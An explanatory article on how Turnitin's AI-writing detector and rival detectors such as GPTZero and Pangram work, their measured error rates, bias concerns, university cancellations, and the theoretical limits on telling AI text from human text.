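# Turnitin's AI detector and the debate over detecting AI-generated text

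## How does Turnitin's detector work, and what are the alternatives?

Turnitin sells schools and universities software for checking student work. For most of its history, the software checked for plagiarism, using a Similarity Report that shows how much of a submitted paper matches text in the company's collection. On 4 April 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Turnitin added to the report an estimate of how much of the paper an AI model wrote. In a white paper, Turnitin (2024) said it served 16,000 institutions in 185 countries and that its detector had processed more than 250 million papers by June 2024.

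People have argued about the reliability of such estimates ever since. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July 2023. Some computer scientists argue that detection will inevitably become less reliable as AI text comes to resemble human text, and others would prefer that AI companies mark their models' output so it can be identified without guessing. Turnitin and rivals such as GPTZero and Pangram still sell detectors, and report that their products mislabel fewer than 1% of human-written texts.

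Turnitin's detector is a classifier, a model trained on labelled human and AI texts to tell the two apart. It gives each text a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it labels a text as AI. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector wrongly labels as AI. The detection rate, which Turnitin calls recall, is the share of AI-written texts that it correctly labels as AI. In Turnitin's example of 40 AI papers and 60 human ones, a detector that flags 30 of the AI papers and 3 of the human ones has a detection rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 5%. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so a seller who wants few false accusations has to accept missing more AI text. Turnitin declines to quote plain accuracy, which can be misleading. If 99 papers in 100 are human, a program that labels everything human is 99% accurate but detects no AI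 text.

### From submission to score

According to Turnitin's guide to the English detector, as of November 2026, the software first drops whatever it predicts is not a real sentence, such as lists, headers, references, data tables, formulas and code. If fewer than 300 words of prose remain, the paper gets no score. The minimum at launch was 150 words. Turnitin doubled it within weeks because the detector does better on longer texts, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023).

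The model then gives each remaining sentence a score between 0 and 1, taking the surrounding text into account. Sentences above a threshold count as AI-written and the rest count as human-written. Turnitin does not disclose the threshold and resets it when it retrains the model. The document's score is the percentage of evaluated sentences above the threshold.

Suppose the software drops an essay's reference list and some bullet points, keeps the other 40 sentences, and scores 12 of them above the threshold. The instructor sees 30%, with the 12 sentences highlighted. This is the share of the kept sentences that scored above the threshold, not the probability that the student used AI. It is also not exactly the share of the whole file, because the dropped material isn't counted. A sentence that barely clears the threshold counts as much as one that scores 0.99, so the percentage doesn't measure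 how confident the classifier was. People easily confuse these readings. Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *GPTZero*, the technical report on that rival detector, that a score of "50% AI" from a two-way classifier might mean that it is certain about half of the text, or half certain about all of it.

If only 7 of the 40 sentences had crossed the threshold, the score would have been 17.5% and the instructor would have seen an asterisk instead of a number. Turnitin had found that false positives are more common when the detector finds less than 20% AI text, so in May 2023 it added an asterisk to those scores. Since July 2024, according to the release notes in Turnitin's *AI writing detection model*, it has hidden the number and the highlights for scores from 1% to 19%.

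### The sliding window and its replacement

In the 2023 design, the classifier split a paper into overlapping segments of five to ten sentences, a few hundred words each, with each segment starting one sentence after the previous one. It scored each segment as a whole, then gave each sentence a weighted average of the scores of all the segments that contained it.

This gives every sentence some context, but it makes the boundaries less clear in mixed text, which a person and an AI model both shaped. With segments of seven sentences, the first human sentence after an AI passage falls into seven segments, and six of those also contain AI text, which raises the sentence's score. This probably explains a pattern that THE Journal reported in the detector's first weeks of use: 54% of wrongly highlighted sentences were right next to real AI writing, and only 10% had none nearby. Very short papers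 fit into a single segment, so the result tends to be all or nothing, and Turnitin warns that the detector may flag a short mixed text as entirely AI.

In October 2026 Turnitin changed the architecture of the English model to improve accuracy at these transitions. The guide's explanation of scoring no longer mentions segments, although an older answer on the same page, about short papers, still does. The guide gives no other details of the new design, so outsiders can't easily judge how much accuracy at the transitions has improved.

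Between those two dates the company mostly widened the training data. Turnitin trained the December 2023 version on AI text reworked by paraphrasing software, and in August 2025 it added detection of humanizers (which it calls bypassers), programs that rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human. For a while the report highlighted paraphrased AI text in purple, but Turnitin merged it into a single "AI-generated" category in August 2026. Separate models cover Spanish, Japanese, Arabic, Turkish, German and Dutch, but they don't detect the use of paraphrasers or humanizers.

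### Does it measure perplexity?

Popular accounts of AI detection usually begin with perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads a text of $L$ tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each step assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms:

$$\log \mathrm{PPL}(s) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

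If the model gave every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4, and at 1/50 it would be 50. Predictable text has low perplexity. Language models write by picking probable next words, so their output should have lower perplexity than human prose.

Turnitin's guide is a little confusing about whether the detector uses word probability. In one answer, Turnitin says that AI models choose words "in a consistent and highly probable fashion", that people do not, and that the classifier has learned these differences. In another, it denies that anyone programmed the model to evaluate perplexity. These statements can both be true. The detector is a transformer, the same kind of neural network that underlies the language models themselves, and it learns whatever patterns separate the human from the AI texts in its training data. Word probability may well be among those patterns even if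 no step in the program computes it. Turnitin admits that, as a result, individual predictions cannot always be explained feature by feature, so a student who asks why the software highlighted a particular sentence may get no answer.

### Turnitin's own error figures

Turnitin claims a false positive rate under 1% "for documents with over 20% of AI writing". The 20% must refer to the detector's own score, because a fully human paper contains no AI writing. A false positive is therefore a human paper that scores 20% or more, and a human paper that gets an asterisk does not count as an error. The 1% is a share of all human papers, so it does not measure what share of flagged papers are human.

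Before each release, Turnitin tests the new model on some 700,000 academic papers written before ChatGPT. According to its white paper, the December 2023 version wrongly flagged 0.51% of 719,877 student papers from before 2019, or about 3,700 papers, compared with 0.70% for the launch version. The sample is large enough to make that average reliable for similar writing, but the rates differ on other collections. In a set of roughly 9,000 essays, the launch version flagged English learners and native speakers at similar rates, 1.35% and 1.30%, both above its 1% ceiling. The December 2023 version flagged just under 0.9% of each group's essays.

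In *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences* (2023), Chechitelli, then Turnitin's chief product officer, put the chance that a highlighted sentence is human-written at around 4%. This is a share of the highlighted sentences, so it is not a false positive rate in the sense used above. Turnitin later found that the launch version flagged 0.42% of sentences in the all-human papers. The 4% figure is the relevant one for an instructor looking at a highlighted sentence in a mixed text.

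Turnitin openly says that it misses some AI text to keep these numbers low. In its 2023 FAQ, it expected to miss up to 15% of AI text and gave the example of a paper scored at 50% that could contain as much as 65% AI writing. The current guide keeps the example but drops the 15% figure, which never matched the example very well. If a detector misses 15% of the AI text and reports 50%, the paper contains about 59% AI writing. For a paper with 65% AI writing to score 50%, the detector would have to miss nearly a quarter of it.

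The white paper's tests put the misses in that range or above it, depending on the material:

| Test set | Launch version (April 2023) | December 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| 2,970 AI and mixed documents | 89.8% | 91.2% |
| 1,768 AI documents, paraphrased by software | 51.7% | 78.3% |
| 7,610 GPT-4 documents | 39.7% | 76.8% |
| 6,649 Llama-2 documents | 99.4% | 99.2% |

The figures are detection rates for whole documents. In November 2026, the guide's list of covered models ended with releases from March 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The detector may still work on models that aren't listed. Turnitin trained the December 2023 version mostly on GPT-3.5 text, and it still caught nearly all the Llama-2 documents. But the launch version missed six in ten GPT-4 documents, so the detection rate can fall sharply when a new model comes out, and no one can predict which model will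 cause this.

All of these numbers come from the seller. In *GPTZero AI Detection Benchmarking*, Adam and Cui complain that competitors can't test Turnitin's detector because the company gives access only to educators. But academics have run their own tests.

### Four ways to detect AI text

*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) sorts detection methods by whether they need the AI company's cooperation. A cooperating company can store everything its models write in a searchable database, or it can build in a watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's word choices that makes the text recognisable later. Without that cooperation, detectors have to examine the text itself, using either a trained classifier or a statistical test that needs no training.

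Of the other classifiers, Pangram is the most similar to Turnitin's. Emi and Spero (2024) describe its training in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*. They started with about 28 million human documents, none later than 2021, and had language models write "mirrors" of some of them, texts with closely matching content, so that the classifier could not rely on differences in subject matter. Most examples were too easy for the classifier to learn from. Emi and Spero therefore ran the partly trained classifier on the pool of human documents, picked out those it wrongly labelled as AI, had mirrors written for them, and trained it again on these harder pairs.

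Statistical tests involve none of that. The crudest one computes a text's perplexity under an available language model and classifies text with low perplexity as AI-generated. It fails on human texts that were in the model's training data, such as Emi and Spero's example of the Declaration of Independence, because the model already predicts their wording well, which makes their perplexity low. DetectGPT, a method from 2023, makes many small changes to a text's wording and checks how its probability changes. AI text tends to sit at a local peak, where almost any change makes it less probable, while human text does not.

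Binoculars, the method of Hans and colleagues, repairs a different weakness of plain perplexity. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. A detector never sees the prompt, and without it the words "capybara" and "astrophysicist" in one sentence look very surprising, so the perplexity came out well above the average for human text. Their remedy is to ask how surprising the text is compared with what a machine would have written in its place. They use two closely related language models, $M_1$ and $M_2$, and divide:

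$$B(s) = \frac{\log \mathrm{PPL}_{M_1}(s)}{\log \mathrm{X\text{-}PPL}_{M_1,M_2}(s)}$$

The denominator, the cross-perplexity, measures how unexpected one model's predictions for the same text are under the other model. An odd subject raises both the numerator and the denominator, so dividing them leaves the writer's own unpredictability. Here low scores point to AI. The capybara text scored 0.73, well under the cutoff of 0.901.

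Such tests need language models that resemble the one that wrote the text, and the strongest commercial models are closed. Adam and colleagues say this is why older open-source detectors perform poorly on texts from recent models. The basic intuition behind the tests may also no longer hold. *Detecting the Machine* (March 2026), a benchmark of detectors, reports that the perplexity signal now points in a counter-intuitive direction.

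### GPTZero, from statistics to training

GPTZero has used both methods. Edward Tian, then a Princeton student, wrote it over winter break and put it online on 2 January 2023, three months before Turnitin launched its detector. More than 30,000 people used it in the first week, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Student Creates App to Detect Essays Written by AI*.

The first version was a statistical test that measured perplexity and "burstiness". Perplexity is how unlikely a text is according to a language model. Tian's *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection* gives the example of a sentence that begins "Hi there, I am an AI", for which a model would rate "assistant" as a likely next word and "potato" as a very unlikely one. As a rule of thumb, Tian took a perplexity above 85 to mean that the author was more likely than not human. Burstiness is how much perplexity and writing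 patterns vary over a document. The reasoning was that anyone can write one bland sentence by accident, but people rarely keep it up for pages as language models do.

In autumn 2023 GPTZero replaced both measures with a trained classifier. It sorts documents into human, AI and mixed, and scores each sentence separately, so it no longer uses one number for both its confidence and the proportion of AI text. It also has classes for human text that an AI model has polished and AI text that software has paraphrased. Keeping such a classifier current takes steady work, and Adam and Cui count 15 releases in 2025.

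In June 2026 Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, announced an agreement to buy the AI detector GPTZero. *'We don't want to be a policeman of the Internet'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that by October GPTZero had more than 20 million registered users and $30 million in annual recurring revenue, and that its founders were leading an "authenticity" team inside Superhuman. Washenko (2026), in *Superhuman has acquired AI authenticity service GPTZero*, called the purchase an "odd-seeming move" because Superhuman also sells AI writing tools. Turnitin's guide warns that its detector will probably flag text from Grammarly's drafting and paraphrasing features, so Superhuman now sells both a detector and tools that produce the kind of text detectors look for. Turnitin also offers AI writing help, though less extensively, through its Clarity add-on, which gives students an AI chat that instructors can set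 to suggest revisions.

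## Why did OpenAI withdraw its detector, and do Turnitin and its rivals do better?

OpenAI released its detector on 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT, and took it offline on 20 July that year because of its "low rate of accuracy". According to the launch announcement, *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the classifier labelled only 26% of the AI texts in a "challenge set" of English texts as "likely AI-written", and gave the same label to 9% of the human texts.

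OpenAI built the classifier in the usual way, by training a language model further on pairs of human and AI texts on the same topic. It warned that the classifier was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, did much worse in languages other than English, and could give wrong answers with high confidence on writing unlike its training data. People could also edit AI text to get past it. Some texts, such as a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, are the same whoever writes them, so they carry no information about their author.

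A different threshold would not have fixed this tool. OpenAI said it had already set the threshold in the web version to keep false positives low, and raising it further would have pushed the detection rate below 26%. But the failure of one early classifier doesn't show that others must fail. The 9% false positive rate is also not directly comparable with the rates under 1% that Turnitin measured on ordinary student papers, because it came from a "challenge set", which usually means deliberately hard cases. OpenAI did claim more generally that it is "impossible to reliably detect all AI-written text", but that is compatible with a detector that catches most of it.

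### How often is a flag right?

An instructor looking at a flagged essay wants to know how likely it is that AI wrote it. That depends on the detector's two error rates and on the base rate, the share of texts in the group that AI wrote.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays were written by AI. At the rates OpenAI reported, its classifier would flag 26 of the AI essays and 81 of the 900 human ones, so only 24% of its flags would be right. A detector with an 85% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, close to what Turnitin claimed in 2023, would flag 85 AI essays and 9 human ones, so 90% of its flags would be right.

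With base rate $b$, detection rate $d$ and false positive rate $f$, the odds that a flagged text is AI-written are

$$\frac{P(\text{AI}\mid\text{flag})}{P(\text{human}\mid\text{flag})}=\frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{d}{f}$$

The ratio $d/f$ is about 2.9 for OpenAI's classifier and 85 for the assumed one. Halving the false positive rate doubles the odds that a flagged text is AI-generated. Raising the detection rate from 85% to 100% increases those odds by less than a fifth, so a seller has good reason to accept some misses.

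The share of flags that are right changes a lot with the base rate:

| Share of essays by AI | OpenAI's classifier | Assumed detector (85%, 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 46% |
| 10% | 24% | 90% |
| 50% | 74% | 99% |

The same problem affects a score such as "98% AI", even if the seller means it as a probability. Schnell points out in *Who Wrote This?* (2026) that a score calibrated on equal numbers of human and AI texts may be wrong in a class where AI essays are much rarer.

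Nobody knows the base rate of AI-written essays in a given class, but 1% is probably too low by now. Do's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* cites a 2026 survey in which 12% of UK undergraduates said they put AI-generated text straight into their submissions, up from 3% in 2024. The share of essays could be lower or higher than this share of students.

Universities often do a simpler calculation, multiplying the number of papers by an assumed false positive rate. Vanderbilt, as Do recounts, multiplied 75,000 papers by 1% and got 750 false flags. The Washington State University memo *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026) did the same with 148,547 papers from autumn 2024 and got about 1,485. Both numbers are estimates, not counts of actual errors. With the 0.51% rate that Turnitin measured for its December 2023 version, Washington State's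 figure would be about 760. The calculation also leaves out correct flags, so an instructor can't use it to judge how far to trust any one flag. If AI wrote a tenth of Washington State's papers and the detector caught 85% of those, there would have been about 12,600 correct flags. Hundreds of false flags would still be a serious matter for the students concerned.

### GPTZero, Pangram and Originality.ai

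Early comparisons were discouraging. Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 tools in 2023, including Turnitin's. Accuracy ranged from 43% to 81% across the tools, and false positive rates from 0 to 50%, according to the summary in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms* (Cheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

The commercial tools have improved a great deal since then. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: novel excerpts, news articles, blogs, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews. For each passage they had four language models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) write a counterpart of similar length and content. They then ran everything through Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an open classifier based on the language model RoBERTa,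 which its developers had trained on output from GPT-2. With the threshold at 0.5, they got these rates:

| Detector | False positive rate | Detection rate (range over the four models) |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.00% | 97.3–98.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.71% | 97.1–99.8% |
| Originality.ai | 0.11% | 62.7–97.3% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 98.2–99.5% |

RoBERTa's high detection rate is worthless because it labels nearly everything as AI. Pangram's zero is impressive, though with 1,992 passages the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15%. I worry more about the choice of texts.

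Half of the human passages came from novels published before 2000, none were student essays, and the AI passages were unedited. When Jabarian and Imas put the AI passages through a humanizer called StealthGPT, GPTZero missed about half or more of them in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones.

GPTZero objected that Jabarian and Imas had read the wrong field in its output. They used the average of the AI probabilities for individual sentences, but the software reports the probability for the whole document in another field. GPTZero re-ran the benchmark using the predicted class for each document and reported one false positive in 1,992 and a detection rate of 99.3%, against 98.9% for Pangram. The objection seems fair, but the re-run also used a newer model, from December 2025, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reading the right field. In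 both sets of results, GPTZero and Pangram did far better than OpenAI's classifier.

A test on student writing points the same way. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, had nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's program in public policy, each with at least five essays of 250 to 500 words. Half of the six admissions cycles came before ChatGPT could have had much effect, so they treated any flag in those years as a false positive. (The last of the three deadlines fell one day after ChatGPT's release.) The rates depend heavily on which labels count as a flag:

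| Essays from 2020–2022 | Only "AI" counts | "AI" or "mixed" counts |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, high confidence only | 0.1–0.3% | 0.6–1.0% |
| GPTZero, any confidence | 0.3–0.4% | 1.0–1.6% |
| Pangram | 0.0–0.1% | 1.4–2.8% |

The ranges cover the three yearly figures. A university using Pangram therefore makes at least ten times as many false accusations if it treats "mixed" as proof of AI use than if it acts only on "AI". Turnitin's definition of a false positive, a human-written paper that scores 20% or more, is arguably closer to the right-hand column.

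The chance of at least one false flag also rises with the number of essays a person submits. Pangram labelled 1.4% of the 2020 essays "AI" or "mixed", but 6.3% of applicants had at least one such essay. If each of five essays had an independent 1.4% chance of being flagged, the figure would be 6.8%, so the errors seem to have fallen almost at random across applicants. If errors were also independent for a student who hands in 30 papers during a degree, a 1% false positive rate would mean a 26% chance of at least one false flag, and a 0.1% rate would mean a 3% chance.

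GPTZero gave Isley and colleagues free access to its software, but they also ran Pangram, and their human-written essays came from the university's own files. They could not measure the detection rate, because nobody knows which later applicants used AI.

That problem affects any test on recent writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), a conference paper, reports that Pangram flagged 14.9% of original abstracts of academic articles from 2023–2025, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Some of the abstracts' writers may well have used AI, so these flags are not confirmed errors, and the rates don't contradict the much lower ones on older essays.

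### Independent tests of Turnitin

Neither Jabarian and Imas nor Isley and colleagues tested Turnitin. Outsiders can send thousands of texts to Pangram or GPTZero through a programming interface, as Jabarian and Imas did with almost 10,000 passages. Only customers can use Turnitin, and the company declined to let Bloomberg test its service, according to the magazine's *Do AI Detectors Work?*. Academics at subscribing universities can submit texts, but their samples have been small.

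Hadra and colleagues (2026) ran 192 texts through Turnitin and Originality.ai, including essays by learners of English, professional writing, AI output and hybrids of human and AI text. They used each detector's percentage to sort the texts into human, hybrid and AI. Turnitin put 61% in the right category and Originality.ai 69%. This three-way sorting is a harder test than the one behind a false positive rate under 1%, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Many of the errors involved hybrids, of which Turnitin correctly identified 31% and Originality.ai only 2%. Both detectors also did worse on longer texts, which is surprising because Turnitin had raised its minimum length after its own tests found the opposite.

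Ibrahim, Al Otaibi and Sibai (2025), in *The Robustness of AI-Classifiers in the Face of AI-Assisted Plagiarism*, tested only Turnitin. They rated its accuracy as above average on plain AI text, slightly lower after paraphrasing and significantly lower after humanizing. An older comparison, Temple University's *Addendum to Evaluating the Effectiveness of Turnitin’s AI Writing Indicator Model*, ran the same samples through ZeroGPT, Copyleaks, Crossplag and Content at Scale. All four seemed less reliable than Turnitin, and none recognised every human sample as human.

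Samples of this size are too small to test Turnitin's main claim. A detector with a 1% false positive rate has a 37% chance of making no errors on 100 human texts. To establish with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 human texts with no false positives, or a larger sample if there are any. There is good independent evidence that GPTZero and Pangram rarely flag human writing, but most of the evidence for Turnitin comes from the company itself.

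### Do detectors flag non-native writers more often?

The best-known evidence against detectors comes from Liang and colleagues, who in 2023 ran 91 human-written essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, through seven detectors. The average false positive rate was 61.3%, according to Schnell. At least one detector flagged 89 of the essays, and all seven flagged 18. Do reports that the same tools did far better on essays by American pupils writing in their first language.

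The likely cause is that people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and familiar constructions, which makes their text more predictable to a language model, or lower in perplexity. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. When Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the essays, the average false positive rate fell to 11.6%.

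Turnitin was not one of the seven detectors, according to Working Educators, a website for teachers. Turnitin's own test found almost no gap between English learners and native speakers. Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or those who had submitted English test scores, more often than other applicants. So the 61.3% figure is a poor guide to current commercial detectors, though it was a fair warning about the tools of early 2023.

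Some free detectors still make errors on that scale. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 openly available detectors on 135,389 pairs of documents from Wordvice, an editing company where Jeong works. None of the detectors came from Turnitin, GPTZero or Pangram. Each pair consists of a non-native speaker's academic manuscript and a native-speaking editor's corrected version, so the author and subject stay the same, as they could not in a comparison of two groups of students.

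On the unedited manuscripts from 2018–2022, false positive rates ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for a method based only on how highly a language model ranks each word. The RoBERTa classifier flagged 93%, close to its 95% in Jabarian and Imas's test. The editors' corrections mostly didn't lower these rates, which suggests that non-native English wasn't the main cause. RoBERTa's rate rose slightly, to 94%, and that of Fast-DetectGPT, a quicker relative of DetectGPT, rose from 25% to 32%. Only MAGE, another trained classifier, improved much, from 17% to 8%. The choice of detector mattered far more than the quality of the English. But a false positive rate near zero doesn't show that a detector can catch AI-generated text, since a detector that never flags anything would also have a rate of zero.

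### Why universities have dropped Turnitin

Washington State cancelled the AI detector in February 2026 but kept the plagiarism checker. Davis, the vice provost, cited false positives and the distress of students who said instructors had wrongly accused them. Some instructors replied that they had used the score only as a reason to look more closely, and that the university already prohibited relying on it alone (WSU Faculty Senate, *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*). Arcadia University did not complain about accuracy. It announced after a pilot in spring 2026 that it would keep the detector, but then let the contract lapse because new terms gave Turnitin a permanent licence to use student papers in developing products, including AI products (Arcadia University, *Turnitin AI Writing Detection*, 2026). Southampton is giving up Turnitin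 altogether, including the plagiarism checker. It blames planned terms that would let the company train AI services on student work (University of Southampton, *Announcement of moving away from Turnitin*). Turnitin has postponed those terms until at least September 2027 (Carrillo, *Turnitin user agreement changes postponed after Higher Education sector backlash*, 2026) and denies the accusations (Times Higher Education, *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI*, 2026). Times Higher Education reported in October that Newcastle and Westminster had also decided not to renew (*More universities end Turnitin contracts as concerns mount*, 2026). By late November, University College London was reviewing its use of Turnitin over the same training concerns (Times Higher Education, *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns*, 2026).

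## Must detection get worse as language models improve?

Commercial detectors work much better than they did in 2023, but that doesn't show they will keep working. Language models learn to write by imitating human text, and if the imitation became perfect, no detector could tell it from human writing. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues worked out how well any detector can do when the imitation is close but not perfect.

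### The limit on every detector

Imagine a list of all possible essays. Each has some probability of coming from a human writer and some probability of coming from an AI model. The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart these two distributions are:

$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{x}\left|P_{\text{AI}}(x)-P_{\text{human}}(x)\right|$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no essay could come from both sources.

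Suppose only three essays were possible, A, B and C. People write them with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the AI model with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. The differences are 30, 0 and 30 percentage points, and half their sum gives a total variation distance of 0.3, or 30 points. A detector that flags only essay C catches 50% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 20% of the human ones. That 30-point gap equals the total variation distance, and flagging any other set of essays would not widen it.

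This is true in general. At a given threshold, a detector flags some set of texts, and TV is the largest possible difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set. Therefore

$$\text{detection rate}\le\text{false positive rate}+\mathrm{TV}$$

AUROC summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a random AI text gets a higher score than a random human text, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Averaging the limit above over all false positive rates from 0 to 1, with the detection rate never exceeding 100%, gives the theorem of Sadasivan and colleagues:

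$$\mathrm{AUROC}\le\frac{1}{2}+\mathrm{TV}-\frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

These limits apply even to detectors that nobody has invented yet. They are also stricter than the AUROC column suggests. Even when the highest possible AUROC is 0.995, a detector with a 1% false positive rate misses at least 9% of AI texts.

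The theorem doesn't specify how large the total variation distance is for real essays. Nobody can measure it directly, because there are too many possible texts.

### Does more text solve the problem?

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), from the same department at the University of Maryland, soon replied with *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. They argued that if the two distributions differ at all, enough independent samples will separate them. Their example is a Twitter account that may be a bot, where one post might reveal very little but an investigator can collect hundreds.

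Coin tosses show how this works. Suppose the AI's coin lands heads 55% of the time and the human's 45%. The TV for a single toss is 0.1, so one toss is nearly useless. For a sequence of about 270 tosses, the TV is 0.9. If the coins differ by only 5 points instead of 10, it takes about 1,080 tosses to get there. In the formula of Chakraborty and colleagues, the number of samples needed to reach an AUROC of $A$ is, up to a constant factor,

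$$n\sim\frac{1}{\mathrm{TV}^2}\log\frac{1}{1-A}$$

Halving the distance between the distributions of human and AI text quadruples the number of samples needed for detection. In one experiment, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it judged pairs of texts from the same source instead of single texts.

A teacher often has only one essay, and an essay of 500 words has perhaps 25 sentences. If each sentence were an independent toss of the first pair of coins, the TV for the whole essay would still be just under 0.4. But sentences in an essay are not independent, so the second half usually adds less new evidence about who wrote it than the first. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a version for dependent sentences, in which the number of sentences required rises as each sentence depends more on the earlier ones. This version assumes that the text divides into independent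 topics, which is doubtful for an essay with a single argument. However, the way sentences follow one another may itself distinguish AI essays, and a calculation that takes sentences one at a time misses this.

The teacher could collect more essays by the same student, but pooling them works only if the student used AI for all of them or none. That condition fits a bot account better than a student, who might use AI only for one assignment they got stuck on.

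Schnell explains why the two results are compatible. The total variation distance (TV) in the theorem depends on what the detector examines, which might be a sentence, an essay or a thousand posts. Chakraborty and colleagues put the TV of the whole collection into the same formula. More text can't make the best possible detector worse, but without further assumptions its errors aren't guaranteed to shrink towards zero.

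Schnell also points out that there is no single distribution of human writing. A schoolchild in an exam and a scientist writing in a second language produce very different prose, and an AI model's output changes with the prompt and the settings. The total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text therefore depends on which writers and which outputs are compared. A detector that works well on one pair of distributions can fail on another, and Turnitin sells the same English detector for all these kinds of text.

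### Do better models write more like people?

The prediction that detection must get worse follows from the theorem only if more advanced models have a smaller total variation distance (TV) from human text. Sadasivan and colleagues call this an assumption and support it with two small experiments.

In one experiment, they trained small neural networks on an artificial language with sequences of three tokens, for which they could compute the TV distance exactly. Larger networks came closer to the original language. In the other, they compared web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model. They sorted all tokens into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. The estimated distance fell as the models got larger. But replacing words with five group labels removes most of the information a detector could use, so the true distances are probably much larger than these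 estimates and may not shrink in the same way.

GPT-2 was also trained only to continue text in a way that resembled its training data. Developers train today's chatbots further to follow instructions, and this seems to make their style less like human writing. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which describes collections of AI text in English and Czech, reports that models without this extra training generally match human styles better than models with it.

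Larger models don't necessarily write more like humans. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared the linguistic features of human and AI text in several genres. Every model's text differed more from the human text than two samples of human text differed from each other. In conversation, stories and news, the closest text came from relatively small models in the Qwen family.

There is some evidence that newer models write more like people. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites a study of Japanese texts in which OpenAI's o1 wrote more like people than the earlier GPT-4o, but it also cites a study in which human stories and AI imitations still fell into separate stylistic groups. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that AI models use a smaller vocabulary than people and vary their phrases less. In *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated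 Text* (2025), Geng and Poibeau expect the gap between human and AI writing to narrow, partly because people pick up habits from AI text, but not to disappear.

### Tests across model generations

Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, tested whether text from newer models is harder to detect. Fifteen general-purpose models from three generations each wrote 1,000 short texts. Every model then judged, without special training, whether each of these texts and each of 1,000 human ones came from a person or a machine. Average accuracy was 52.0% for the oldest generation (hardly better than guessing), 60.5% for the middle one and 93.7% for the newest.

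| Models acting as detectors | AI text missed: 2023–early 2024 models | AI text missed: 2024–25 models | AI text missed: 2026 models | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–early 2024 | 84.1% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 13.0% |
| 2024–25 | 39.9% | 39.6% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| 2026 | 7.2% | 6.1% | 13.4% | 3.6% |

Newer text was harder to detect. The 2026 models missed it about twice as often as they missed older text. But models improved much faster at detecting AI text than at imitating people. When each generation of models was tested on text from its own generation, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 61.9% and then to 91.5%.

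The human texts came from a public dataset, so the newest models may have seen some of them in training. The models' average false positive rate of 3.6% is also too high for judging students. If 2026 models wrote a tenth of the essays, about 27% of the flagged essays would be by humans. The best detector, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 99.2% accurate, much better than the average.

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) used still newer models and a much larger collection of 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each detected 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One co-author, Emi, works at Pangram Labs and another at Google DeepMind, so both had an interest in the result. But Yuan and colleagues, at universities in Britain and China,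 found the same upward trend without testing Pangram.

Desai and colleagues also tracked the trend across 72 models. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy at identifying who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Memorised test data probably doesn't explain this, since accuracy was at most 3.4% lower on 200 stories from after the models' training cutoffs.

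A detector's detection rate can't exceed its false positive rate plus the TV, so if a detector catches 97% of AI texts with almost no false positives, the TV must be about 0.97 or more for the kinds of text in the test. Three and a half years after Sadasivan and colleagues first made their argument, the TV for unedited AI text is still far above the range where the theorem would rule out a useful detector.

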